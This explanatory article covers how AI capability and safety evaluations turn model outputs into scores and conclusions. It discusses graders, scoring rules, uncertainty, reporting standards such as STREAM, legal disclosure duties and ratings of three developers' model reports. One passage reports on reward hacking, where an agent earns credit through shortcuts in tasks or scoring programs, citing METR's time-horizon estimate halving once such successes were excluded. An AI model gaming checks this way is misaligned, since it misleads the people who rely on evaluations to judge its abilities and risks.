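# Transparency of scoring and judgement in AI capability and safety evaluations

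## How an AI system's output becomes a score and a conclusion

An AI evaluation tests an AI system against a stated criterion, which may be a capability, such as writing working software, or a safety property, such as refusing to help with a crime. Developers run evaluations before they release a system, and government institutes and independent firms run their own. Most readers see the result as a single figure, such as 62%, or as a sentence about danger, such as a statement that the system gives a novice no meaningful help in making a weapon. Before either reaches the public, people decide which questions to ask, what counts as a good answer, who marks the answers, how to add up the marks and what the total means. The transparency of scoring and judgement is the degree to which evaluators disclose those decisions.

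### From criterion to conclusion

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a system can work out why a laboratory experiment failed. The test would pass through nine stages.

| Stage | What the evaluator settles | In the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What to measure | Diagnosing a failed biology experiment as well as a trained technician |
| Items | The individual questions or tasks | 100 descriptions of experiments that went wrong |
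| Elicitation | How to draw out performance: prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget | One standard prompt, no internet access, three attempts per item |
| Answer key or rubric | What counts as a good answer | A rubric worth 10 points per diagnosis |
| Grader | Who or what applies the key or rubric | An AI model, with biologists checking a sample |
| Scoring rule | How grades become a reported number | 6 points is a pass; the item scores the mean of its three attempts |
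| Uncertainty | How far the number might move on a repeat | A 95% interval around the total |
| Comparison or threshold | What to hold the number against | A pre-set threshold of 60% |
| Risk conclusion | What the results mean for capability or danger | Whether the system could replace an expert adviser to a novice |

This sequence is meant to make the process easier to explain, and no standards body has issued it. It is close to the six reporting categories that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST about its January 2026 draft guidance, uses a similar order: objectives, running, and analysis and reporting.

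The criterion is usually something that nobody can observe directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls it a construct, the psychologists' term for a theoretical trait that a test is intended to measure. Test items stand in for the construct and can represent it badly. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a test has content validity if it covers the full scope of the construct, not just a part that is easy to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators, warns that automatic grading can pull evaluators towards constructs that a machine can readily score. A multiple-choice version of the laboratory test would be simple to mark, but it would no longer require the system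 to produce its own diagnosis.

Elicitation includes the wording of the prompt, and the International Network also lists how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, which company's servers run it, and whether its safeguards are on. When evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, a capable system looks incapable. They make the opposite error when they adjust prompts and settings on the same items used for the reported score, because the score then partly reflects the adjustment. The Network's guidance counts this among the most common and consequential errors.

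### Programs, people and AI models as graders

Scoring by program suits items whose answers can be checked mechanically. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers*, part of the manual for its Inspect evaluation software, describes several such checks. The program may require the whole output to equal the expected answer, look for the expected answer anywhere in the output, extract an answer with a search pattern, compare multiple-choice letters, or test whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. For software tasks, it can run tests on the code. For an agent (a system that acts through tools over many steps), it can inspect the final state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of Claude, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether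 the reservation exists in the database.

Scoring programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they reject valid answers written in a form nobody anticipated. Readers therefore need to know the matching rule. If the expected answer is "42", a program that searches for those characters anywhere in the output also accepts "the answer is not 42", while one that requires an exact match rejects "forty-two".

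People can grade work for which no mechanical check exists, and Anthropic treats expert verdicts as the standard for calibrating automated graders. But human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A reader needs to know the graders' qualifications, how many of them marked each answer, what instructions they had, and whether they knew which answers came from a machine. The reader also needs to know how often the graders disagreed and how the evaluator settled those disagreements. Evaluators often measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance.

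An automated grader, also called an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model) or "autograder", is an AI model that grades answers, usually using a rubric. It can grade far more free-text answers than a panel of experts could, but it may grade the same answer differently on a second run. To assess its grades, readers need to know the exact version of the model, the prompt and rubric, how many times each answer was graded, how those grades were combined, and any comparison with human grades. The International Network advises evaluators to make that comparison on a representative sample.

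Graders also differ in how much freedom they have. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that borrows its categories from the refereeing of war games, distinguishes a fixed scoring rule, a rubric that the grader may adjust within bounds, and holistic grading, in which the grader alone sets the standard. Any of these can be used with a panel of graders. In the common arrangement, the prompt contains a rubric and the AI model chooses the score. Epstein places this closest to holistic grading, although a reader told that there was "a rubric" might assume something stricter. In all these arrangements, a score on open-ended work reflects both the work and the grader.

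One item may have several graders. A program might check that a piece of code runs while an AI model grades its clarity. Anthropic describes a weighted rule, under which the combined grades must reach a threshold, and a binary rule, under which every grader must pass the answer. Code that runs but is hard to read could pass under the weighted rule and fail under the binary one.

### One item, three attempts

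On one item in the laboratory test, the system's three diagnoses earn 8, 4 and 6 points out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, the first and third pass and the second fails. If the evaluator raises the pass mark to 7, the third also fails, even though the answer and its score are unchanged.

| Scoring rule for the item | Pass mark 6 | Pass mark 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the three attempts | 0.67 | 0.33 |
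| Majority of attempts | 1 | 0 |
| At least one attempt passes | 1 | 1 |
| All attempts must pass | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit: mean points out of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Most of these rules are built into evaluation software. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the mean, which Inspect applies by default, majority, at least *k* successes, and the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. The software first combines the attempts at each item, then computes a figure over all the items, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. If every item in the laboratory test went like this one, the system's total at a pass mark of 6 would be 100% on first attempts, 67% on the mean, 100% by majority and 0% if all attempts had to pass.

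The gap widens with the number of attempts. If a system succeeds on three out of four attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, in Anthropic's worked example. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Each figure suits a different use. A programmer who can test several proposed fixes needs only one that works, whereas a customer expects the same service every time. Someone seeking to misuse a system can keep trying, so a one-attempt score may understate what that person could obtain. The evaluator has to choose the scoring rule that fits the purpose, and readers need to know which rule was used.

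### What a reader needs to interpret "62%"

Suppose the laboratory test yields a headline figure of 62%, with one attempt per item and a plain pass or fail. The number of items determines how precise that figure is. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian industry ministry, uses the example of 83% on 100 questions, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. An interval of this kind is the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with different but similar questions. For a share *p* of passes on *n* items, the Wilson formula gives its two ends as

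(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

UK AISI recommends this formula for pass-or-fail grades because the interval it gives always stays between 0 and 100%. For 62 passes in 100, it gives roughly 52% to 71%, and for 620 passes in 1,000, 59% to 65%. A rival system with 66 passes in 100 would therefore not be clearly better than one with 62. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for an error in the rubric or a grader that is lenient on every answer.

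A score also depends on which items the evaluator counts. If the system refused 20 of the 100 questions and passed 62, its score is 62% when refusals count as failures and 77.5% when the evaluator drops them. Badly formatted answers and technical errors raise the same problem. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with four items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error, and one case in which the automated grader's verdict was unreadable. Inspect leaves out the last two, provided the run continues after the error, and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the error had occurred while the system was still working on the third item, and the evaluator had chosen to grade the unfinished work, a failing grade would have made the accuracy 1/3. Inspect's usual answer-extracting checks also count a failure when the system under test doesn't follow the required format, whereas an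 item is dropped from the score when the grader doesn't follow its own.

Besides the item count and the denominator, a reader of the bare figure would need to know:

- which version of the system took the test, with which prompts, tools and safeguards;
- what the items ask for, and in what format, since random guessing alone scores 25% on four-option questions;
- who or what graded the answers, against which key or rubric and with what pass mark;
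- how many attempts the system had and how the evaluator merged them;
- what novices, experts or earlier systems score on the same items, and whether the evaluator set a threshold before seeing the result.

### Grading an answer and judging the results

"Judgement" has two senses in this field. A grader judges a single output, for example by giving 6 points to a diagnosis that names the contaminated reagent. An evaluator judges the results as a whole, for example to decide whether the system could replace an expert adviser.

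Evaluators could accept every grade in the laboratory test and still reach different conclusions. The system scored 62%, above the 60% threshold, but the interval runs from 52% to 71%, which includes scores below the threshold. One evaluator might declare the capability present, a second might order a larger test, and a third might argue that written diagnoses are weak evidence of how much the system would help at an actual laboratory bench. Readers therefore need both the rubric, to see how the answers earned their points, and the evaluator's reasoning, to see how the score led to the conclusion.

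### Transparency, reproducibility, reliability and validity

NIST names validity, transparency and reproducibility as separate aims of evaluation practice, and measurement theory adds reliability.

Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can see how an evaluator got from outputs to a conclusion. An evaluator who publishes the rubric, the grader's instructions and the pass mark is transparent about grading, even if the rubric is poor. Reproducibility is whether someone else who follows the same procedure gets the same result, as when a second laboratory runs the same 100 items on the same model version and again gets about 62%. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across repetitions or graders, as when two biologists mark the same diagnoses separately and nearly always agree. Validity is whether a test measures what its makers claim. The laboratory test would not be valid if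 the system could earn high marks through fluent prose without finding the fault.

An evaluation can have one of these properties and lack another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error, so a grader that always adds two points for confident wording is reliable but not valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that reliability is necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce its score while covering too little of the construct. Transparency does not guarantee any of the other three properties, since full disclosure may only show readers that a test is bad. A careful evaluator may also publish almost nothing about a sound test, in which case outsiders have to take its soundness on trust.

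### Where evaluators document scoring

The scoring details for a single result may be in several places. The developer's model report, also called a model card or system card, describes a released model and its tests, and often contains a risk conclusion. If the test items come from a benchmark, a published test that many evaluators reuse, the benchmark paper explains where the items came from and how its designers intended them to be scored. A code repository can contain the scoring rule that was actually used, including details such as how it combines three attempts into one score. Leaderboards rank many systems by score, but don't always include the settings used for each entry. Outside evaluators publish their own reports, and ISED Canada asks them to disclose any relationship with the developer.

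A developer may turn a published benchmark's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, in which case the benchmark paper no longer describes the test behind the developer's figure. Public documents may also omit some details for good reason. ISED Canada accepts that evaluators should hold back questions that would help someone build a weapon, working methods for getting around safeguards, and test items that could leak into the training data of later models. In such cases, it asks evaluators to describe how they built and checked the dataset, with invented sample questions where possible, and to consider sharing the sensitive material with governments or other trusted bodies.

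## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose about scoring

Several groups have listed what evaluators should publish about a test. They based their lists on literature reviews, interviews and rounds of comment, so the lists reflect what experts believe readers need. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is the most specific about grading. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, which developers run to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

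### How STREAM grades a report

The three lead authors each wrote a draft that built on a co-author's earlier checklist for analysing test reports. They merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

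The standard's 28 criteria fall into six categories:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): which danger the test bears on, which scores would rule a capability in or out, and an example item with an answer.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): the criteria in the table below.
- Model elicitation (3): the model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.
- Model performance (3): summary statistics, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
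- Baseline performance (5): how people did on the same test, or why the evaluator made no human comparison and what it used instead.
- Results interpretation (5): the conclusion about risk, the results that would have overturned it, a forecast of near-term performance, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Each criterion lists minimum details and further details. A report earns half a point if it gives all the minimum details, and a full point if it also gives all or most of the further ones. Further details cannot make up for a missing minimum detail. For example, if an evaluator reports that five people graded the answers and explains how they were recruited, but omits their qualifications, the report earns no points on that criterion.

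| Subject | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Items | How many items the model answered | If these were a subset, the size of the full test and how the evaluator chose them |
| Format and scoring | The answer format, such as multiple choice or short answer | Item weights, unobvious metrics, and any departure from the test designer's scoring, with a reason |
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it, with their qualifications and affiliation | Any quality checks, and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
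| Human graders | Their qualifications and affiliations | Their number, recruitment and any training |
| Human grading process | The gist of the rubric and instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item, and how the evaluator settled disagreements |
| Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a reason why none is suitable |
| Automated grader | The base model | Fine-tuning or other changes to it |
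| Automated grading process | The gist of the rubric and instructions, and how the grader judged answers | An example prompt, and whether the evaluator combined several grades per answer |
| Validation of the automated grader | Whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another automated grader | An agreement statistic and the share of answers compared, or a reason for not validating |

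McCaslin and colleagues justify each disclosure they request by describing an error that could go unnoticed without it. An overly rigid rubric, such as one that rejects an answer in different units, can make a capable model look weak, while a lenient one rewards guesses. A majority vote among graders may hide legitimate dissent, and a single arbiter may have too much influence. An automated grader may favour answers from models of its own family.

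The standard also comes with invented passages that illustrate exemplary reporting. In one, three graders mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes, and exclude the 7% of responses on which they cannot reach consensus. A reader would learn from this that the score leaves out the most contested answers, which an agreement statistic alone would not reveal.

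Another passage, on validation, describes three microbiologists regrading a random 10% of the answers (192 of 1,920). Their grades have a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it would stay the same if the automated grader gave every answer two points too many. To tell whether the grader is lenient, a reader would also need the average difference between its grades and the experts', which the standard does not specifically request.

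The standard by McCaslin and colleagues rates only the quality of reporting, so an evaluator that never validated its automated grader can still earn the full point by explaining why. They accept that a report can comply even when its evaluations are badly flawed, provided that outsiders can find the flaws. They also warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### Why fewer than 28 criteria apply to one test

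Some of the 28 criteria apply only to certain kinds of evaluation. Of the nine grading criteria, three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, so none of these six apply to a multiple-choice test. Three of the baseline criteria apply if the evaluator tested people, and the other two apply if it did not. Therefore, 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, and 19 apply to one without. For the laboratory test described earlier, which has free-text answers and an automated grader, 23 would apply if technicians had also taken it.

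No single test is subject to all 28 criteria, because some apply only to tests with a human baseline and others only to tests without one. McCaslin and colleagues treat a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies "all 28 criteria". This makes sense only if the phrase means all the criteria that apply. An auditor who divided every test's points by 28 would penalise multiple-choice tests for having no graders to describe.

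The standard also counts only what is in the model report itself. A report gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark designers' own paper. This gives readers one place to look, but a report can score low because it omits facts that are public elsewhere. The answer key is a partial exception, because if the benchmark is public and unmodified, the report can meet the minimum by naming the benchmark and its designers' affiliation.

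### What other standards add

Other proposals cover different stages of scoring, and some of them hardly touch the grader at all.

| Standard | Answer key or rubric | Grader | Scoring rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Authors, checks, ambiguous items | Qualifications or model, process, agreement, validation | Weights, metrics, changes to the designer's rule | Threshold, evidence that would overturn it, disagreements |
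| Audit Cards | Refers to standards for the type of test | Expertise, background and pay of the auditors | Interpretation of scores | Assumptions and limitations |
| Evaluation Cards | Definition of a correct answer, evidence for it, edge cases | Training, pay and consent of people; prompt and settings of AI models; blinding | Refusals, malformed and partial answers, software failures | Decisions that depend on the result |
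| ISED Canada | Instructions given to human graders | Version and prompt of an automated grader; extent of human audit | Equation or code | Uncertainty, limits, conflicts of interest |
| OpenAI's playbook | Checks for wrong keys and unfair criteria | No specific request | Effect of refusals and of confirmed cheating | The type of claim the test supports |
| Adjudication statement | Full text and order of items | Exact version and settings, agreement, repeat run | Freedom to depart from the rubric; treatment of abstentions | Number of graded items behind each conclusion |

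*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks auditors to report mainly on the circumstances of an evaluation: who they were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations for each of these. For the details of grading, the proposal refers readers to the literature on each type of test, so a completed card might not show how the evaluator marked an answer.

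*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a wider framework, based on 730 recommendation items that two reviewers extracted from 52 papers. Under scoring and validation, it covers how evaluators define a correct answer, construct rubrics, train graders and check the quality of their grading. It also covers how the scoring classifies refusals, partial answers, malformed outputs and answer-extraction failures. In the laboratory test, the treatment of refusals alone changed the score. The framework also goes beyond STREAM by recommending that evaluators report how they assessed whether blinding worked, which matters because graders who can recognise a model's prose style are not effectively blinded.

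Evaluators are free to fill in part of the Evaluation Cards framework. Reuel and colleagues separately built software that applies some of the framework to public results. They say several earlier proposals, including STREAM, Audit Cards and the 2025 Eval Factsheets, cover a reporting framework only partially or indirectly.

The guidance from ISED Canada is shorter and applies to all evaluators. It recommends that they disclose the equation or code behind a metric, the version and prompt of an automated grader, and the instructions given to human graders. They should also explain why they chose these methods and how far people audited the automated grades. Its example is an automated grader that counts refusals and consistently misclassifies them in one direction. Checking a sample by hand could catch such an error.

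OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on how a score can mislead even when the grader works as designed. A system may earn credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring program, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. As an example, it cites a test in which METR, an independent evaluator, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete. The estimate was initially about 13 hours of human work, but fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes obtained by reward hacking.

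OpenAI's closing list of details for future standards covers the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation and the validity checks. It does not mention the rubric, the grader's instructions or agreement between graders. The list reflects the company's concern with evaluations of agents, in which a program often checks the final state and the main uncertainty is how the agent reached it. OpenAI has an interest in these standards because outside evaluators test its models.

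Government guidance on the later stages of scoring is less complete. NIST issued AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft for voluntary use, with comments open until March 31, 2026. In a comment on the draft, Princeton SAGE argued that accuracy was an insufficient objective and that NIST should treat reliability as a separate one. The International Network's guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the interpretation of results, red-team testing of safeguards, and tests of agents. For agent tests, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents.

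### The adjudication statement

In October 2026 Epstein proposed that every evaluation with an AI grader should publish a short account of how the grading worked, which he calls an adjudication statement. It has eight parts:

1. The method: how the grader makes its rulings, how far it may depart from the rubric, whether it may abstain, and how abstentions count.
2. The grader in full: the dated version of the model, the company serving it, its settings, and the software through which the evaluator called it, including the treatment of refusals and unreadable verdicts.
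3. The text of the rubric and the order in which the grader saw the items.
4. Agreement between graders or, with a single grader, the share of rulings that change when a model from another developer grades the same items.
5. The grader's share of the variance in scores, or of the final score.
6. The human audit: who did it, on how many items, and how often they disagreed with the grader.
7. The load-bearing count, which is the number of graded items on which each headline conclusion rests.
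8. The noise floor, which is the share of rulings that change when the same grader marks the same items twice.

The fifth part is easiest to see when a program and an AI model each award some of the marks. Suppose the program awards 85 of 100 points for facts it can check mechanically, and the AI model awards the other 15. Replacing the AI model can then change a system's total by at most 15 points, but that could still reverse the order of two systems with similar totals or move one of them over a threshold.

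None of the other standards includes a count of the graded items that support a particular claim. An evaluation may have hundreds of graded items and still base its most striking claim on a dozen of them. A reader who knows only the total would overestimate the evidence for that claim.

Epstein's own completed statement suggests that evaluators need to plan for one before testing begins, although he writes that they can fill in every part except the last from records they already keep. His statement discloses that he did not record the dated versions of the AI models or their temperature settings, and that no human audit had taken place. It offers the rubric text on request. Disclosing these gaps is useful to readers. The proposal comes from a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, so it has less expert consultation behind it than STREAM.

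### How much weight expert agreement can bear

All these proposals call for evaluators to describe, at least in outline, how they graded or scored answers, and most call for some check on the grading to be reported. This agreement is evidence that people who read and write evaluation reports find such details useful, but it cannot show that disclosing a particular detail would change a reader's view of the result, or that changing the practice it describes would change the score.

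The counts behind the proposals are limited in the same way, because they measure only how often papers raised each subject. Of the 25 papers that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 19 recommended, at least as a minor point, that auditors explain how they carried out the evaluation, and only 11 that they explain how they were chosen and paid. Undisclosed payments could still distort results more than undisclosed procedures do.

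Reuel and colleagues state a similar reservation. Their two reviewers agreed closely on how to classify the 730 recommendations, with Cohen's kappa between 0.865 and 0.895 on the dimensions that allowed one label. But they state in their codebook that classifying a recommendation does not endorse or prioritise it. The high kappa therefore measures agreement on what each recommendation is about, not on whether it is worth following.

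The proposals are also not independent of one another. Evaluation Cards draws on 52 papers, including STREAM and Audit Cards, and Anka Reuel is an author of both card proposals. A request that appears in all three documents may therefore have carried over from one to another.

McCaslin and colleagues also wanted to avoid imposing much extra work on company safety teams, and they adapted or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as potentially sensitive. A criterion may therefore be missing because disclosure would be too much work or too sensitive, even if it matters to the result. The remaining criteria carry equal points, so evaluators get as much credit for stating the number of items as for validating an automated grader. Researchers would have to vary one scoring choice at a time, holding the rest constant, to rank the criteria by their effect on results.

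### Legal duties

Laws have so far been less specific than these proposals. In a 2025 survey of 21 governance frameworks, including regulations and companies' own safety policies, Staufer and colleagues found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. California's SB 53, signed after the survey in September 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redactions. The law sets no requirements for rubrics, graders or agreement statistics.

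Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The reports include random samples of inputs and outputs from relevant evaluations, so the office could regrade some answers itself. The public may get only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, included a duty to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the procedure. The state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

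### Reasons for withholding details

The most serious reason for secrecy is that a test may contain dangerous information. A question about how to enhance a pathogen can reveal a promising route, and a good answer can amount to instructions. STREAM allows evaluators to redact such material while still showing what the task involves. In one example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen's name, the trait in question and the laboratory steps. The reader can still see what kind of answer the question requires, roughly how long the hidden passages are, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

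ISED Canada recommends keeping part of each benchmark private to guard against leaked test items, and comparing scores on the public and private parts. A much higher public score would suggest that a model had trained on the public items. A small private part offers limited protection, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training material. ISED Canada concludes that only withholding a large share would substantially reduce the risk, but evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

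A developer that knows an automated grader's exact prompt can train a model to produce whatever the grader rewards. Reuel and colleagues include scorers among the components that evaluators may need to keep secret, and want evaluators to describe what they withhold and how that limits reproducibility. An evaluator could, for example, publish the rubric's main headings and how closely the grader's scores match experts', but keep the exact wording private.

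Commercial value is the hardest reason for withholding details for outsiders to assess. STREAM aims to avoid requiring developers to reveal proprietary methods, and OpenAI makes its list of reporting details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". A reader can see why a pathogen's name is missing, but usually cannot tell whether a prompt was withheld because it has commercial value or because it would make the test look weak.

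These reasons apply to questions, attack methods and some prompts, but much less to most of the grading details in STREAM. Disclosing the number of graders, their level of agreement, the pass mark and the method of combining repeated grades would give almost no help to someone trying to build a weapon and would not leak any test items.

### Disclosure tiers and attestation

ISED Canada suggests that evaluators share sensitive material with trusted bodies, as part of a scheme with three audiences: the public, the trusted bodies, and the developers who have to fix the problems found. For the laboratory test, the public might see a few invented questions, the structure of the rubric and the agreement figures. A government institute might receive all 100 items with their grades, and the developer might receive a full account of any vulnerability. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body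 of AI developers, likewise describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm evaluations and safety claims and to add methodological independence.

McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that only the middle tier can see. The developer leaves these details out of its model report, gives them to an independent party such as a government AI safety institute, and confirms in the report that it has done so. The independent party then provides a statement about what it received. A developer that follows this procedure loses no points for the omission.

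The value of an attestation depends on what the third party did. An institute that received a rubric can confirm that it exists, one that read it can comment on its quality, and one that regraded a sample of answers can report how often its grades matched. The details that Staufer and colleagues request about auditors are also useful here: who they are, what access and time they had, who selected them and who paid. Without those details, readers would have to trust the attester as they would otherwise have had to trust the developer.

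## What developers' model reports say about grading

McCaslin and colleagues meant STREAM to serve both as a checklist for developers and as a tool for rating existing reports. Two months after STREAM was published, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to rate the reports for OpenAI's o3 (April 16, 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 22, 2025) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27, 2025). All three reports came out before STREAM, so the ratings describe what developers published without its checklist.

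### Rating three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues looked for public reports on frontier models from companies that had voluntarily committed to test for chemical and biological risk. They took one report per company and required enough detail to compare it with STREAM. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about these tests to compare, so the sample is skewed towards companies that document their models better.

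They rated each benchmark separately, because a developer may document one test well and another badly. They applied every relevant criterion to each benchmark, except the criteria about interpreting results, which they applied once per report. The comparison omits red-team exercises and trials of how much a model helps human novices, because STREAM does not cover them.

For most tests, two of the three authors worked separately. Each noted the passages, tables and figures relevant to a criterion, rated it as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote a short reason. All three authors then met to review the ratings, settling most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote. Afterwards they sent a summary to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the results. For lack of time, only one analyst read the Gemini report before the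 group meeting.

### Results of the comparison

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best rating that any test in any of the reports earned. By that measure, developers at least partially satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. No report even partially satisfied the other seven.

Individual tests did much worse than this composite.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
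|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version (questions about laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Subset of LAB-Bench (biology research questions), the report's best result | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests, the report's joint best results | 5 of 19 |

Both o3 rows come from the same report. It provides over half of what STREAM requests about the ProtocolQA result, but little more than a third of what STREAM requests about the long-form questions. A single transparency score for the whole report would hide that difference.

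These counts don't distinguish partial from full satisfaction. Under STREAM's own scoring, a partial rating earns half a point, so a report that combined the best practices of all three companies would earn 12 out of 23 points, with eight from the fully satisfied criteria and four from the eight partially satisfied ones.

STREAM's 28 criteria reduce to the headline result's denominator of 23 if the parallel criteria for human and automated graders are counted together, and so are those for tests with and without a human baseline. Under STREAM's rules, 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline and 23 to a free-text one. Yet the paper gives 20 for the open-ended ProtocolQA and 23 for the LAB-Bench subset, whose version of ProtocolQA was originally multiple choice. Reed and colleagues don't explain the difference in their text. They may have classified the grading in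 a way that isn't obvious, or the two denominators may have been swapped. As printed, the o3 test scores higher, with 55% against 48%. Swapping the denominators reverses the order, so no conclusion should rest on this small gap.

### What the comparison shows about grading

In their written findings, Reed and colleagues name three of the seven criteria that no report satisfied: an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. None of these three is among STREAM's nine criteria on construction, grading and scoring. The other four, and the ratings on the grading criteria, are in the paper's summary chart and the accompanying spreadsheet of ratings and reasons. In the text, Reed and colleagues don't say whether developers in general document graders better or worse than elicitation or baselines, but they do discuss several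 omissions that affect how a reader would interpret a grade.

OpenAI explained clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio designed, OpenAI said that the model had to choose a single answer but did not discuss how this might affect the result. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and the choice of version affected whether o3 appeared to have improved on its predecessor. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI had no published standard to depart from. It could still have warned readers that the easier format might leave little room for a better model to score higher.

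Another gap was the lack of human scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could tell that it was better than its predecessors but not whether it was good enough to cause concern. Reed and colleagues redrew the company's chart with expert scores from published papers. In their version, Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini. Reed and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who missed the note would overestimate the model's advantage.

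The Claude Opus 4 report includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Anthropic said it covered knowledge of such weapons and of specific steps in making them, but gave no example. Readers therefore could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a procedure, or whether a brief summary would earn the same marks as precise technical instructions. They can use the number of questions to calculate the uncertainty in a score (for a score of 50%, the 95% Wilson interval is about 34% to 66%), but this does not help them if they don't know what a correct answer looks like.

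Such omissions matter more for private tests than for public ones. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers by the AI research institute Epoch AI, found that the most common biological tests in their recent model reports were benchmarks with publicly described questions and methods. The benchmark designers' paper often supplies what the model report omits, and Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could improve many of their reports simply by copying details such as the number of questions and the scores of human experts. For a test that a developer built or commissioned privately, the model report may be the only public account of the grading.

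The three companies also left out different details. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores on it. Because each company published a detail that a competitor omitted, secrecy and technical difficulty are not convincing explanations for those gaps. The details that nobody published are harder to explain. Reed and colleagues consider that developers may not have thought of them, or that a practical constraint, such as security or commercial value, may have discouraged disclosure. Three reports written before the standard existed are not enough to show which explanation is right.

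Missing elicitation details also make the other numbers harder to interpret. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argues that the companies elicit too little of their models' capabilities and share too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall is. Even perfect grading would not correct such a shortfall, because the graded answers would be weaker than the model could have given.

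### How far the comparison generalises

Three reports from one spring cannot represent the industry. The selection also favoured companies that published more, and those left out for publishing too little would presumably have scored lower. The comparison covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers may document cyber tests or tests of refusals differently, particularly where a program rather than a person or model does the grading.

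The raters, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, are among the eight people who wrote STREAM, the standard they were applying. They therefore understood each criterion in detail, but they also had an interest in showing that the standard was useful and that current reports fell short of it. The companies' chance to object offers some protection against bias, as do the raters' written reasons, which let an outsider check a rating against the passage it rests on. The raters acknowledge that reasonable people could apply the same rubric and disagree with some of their ratings.

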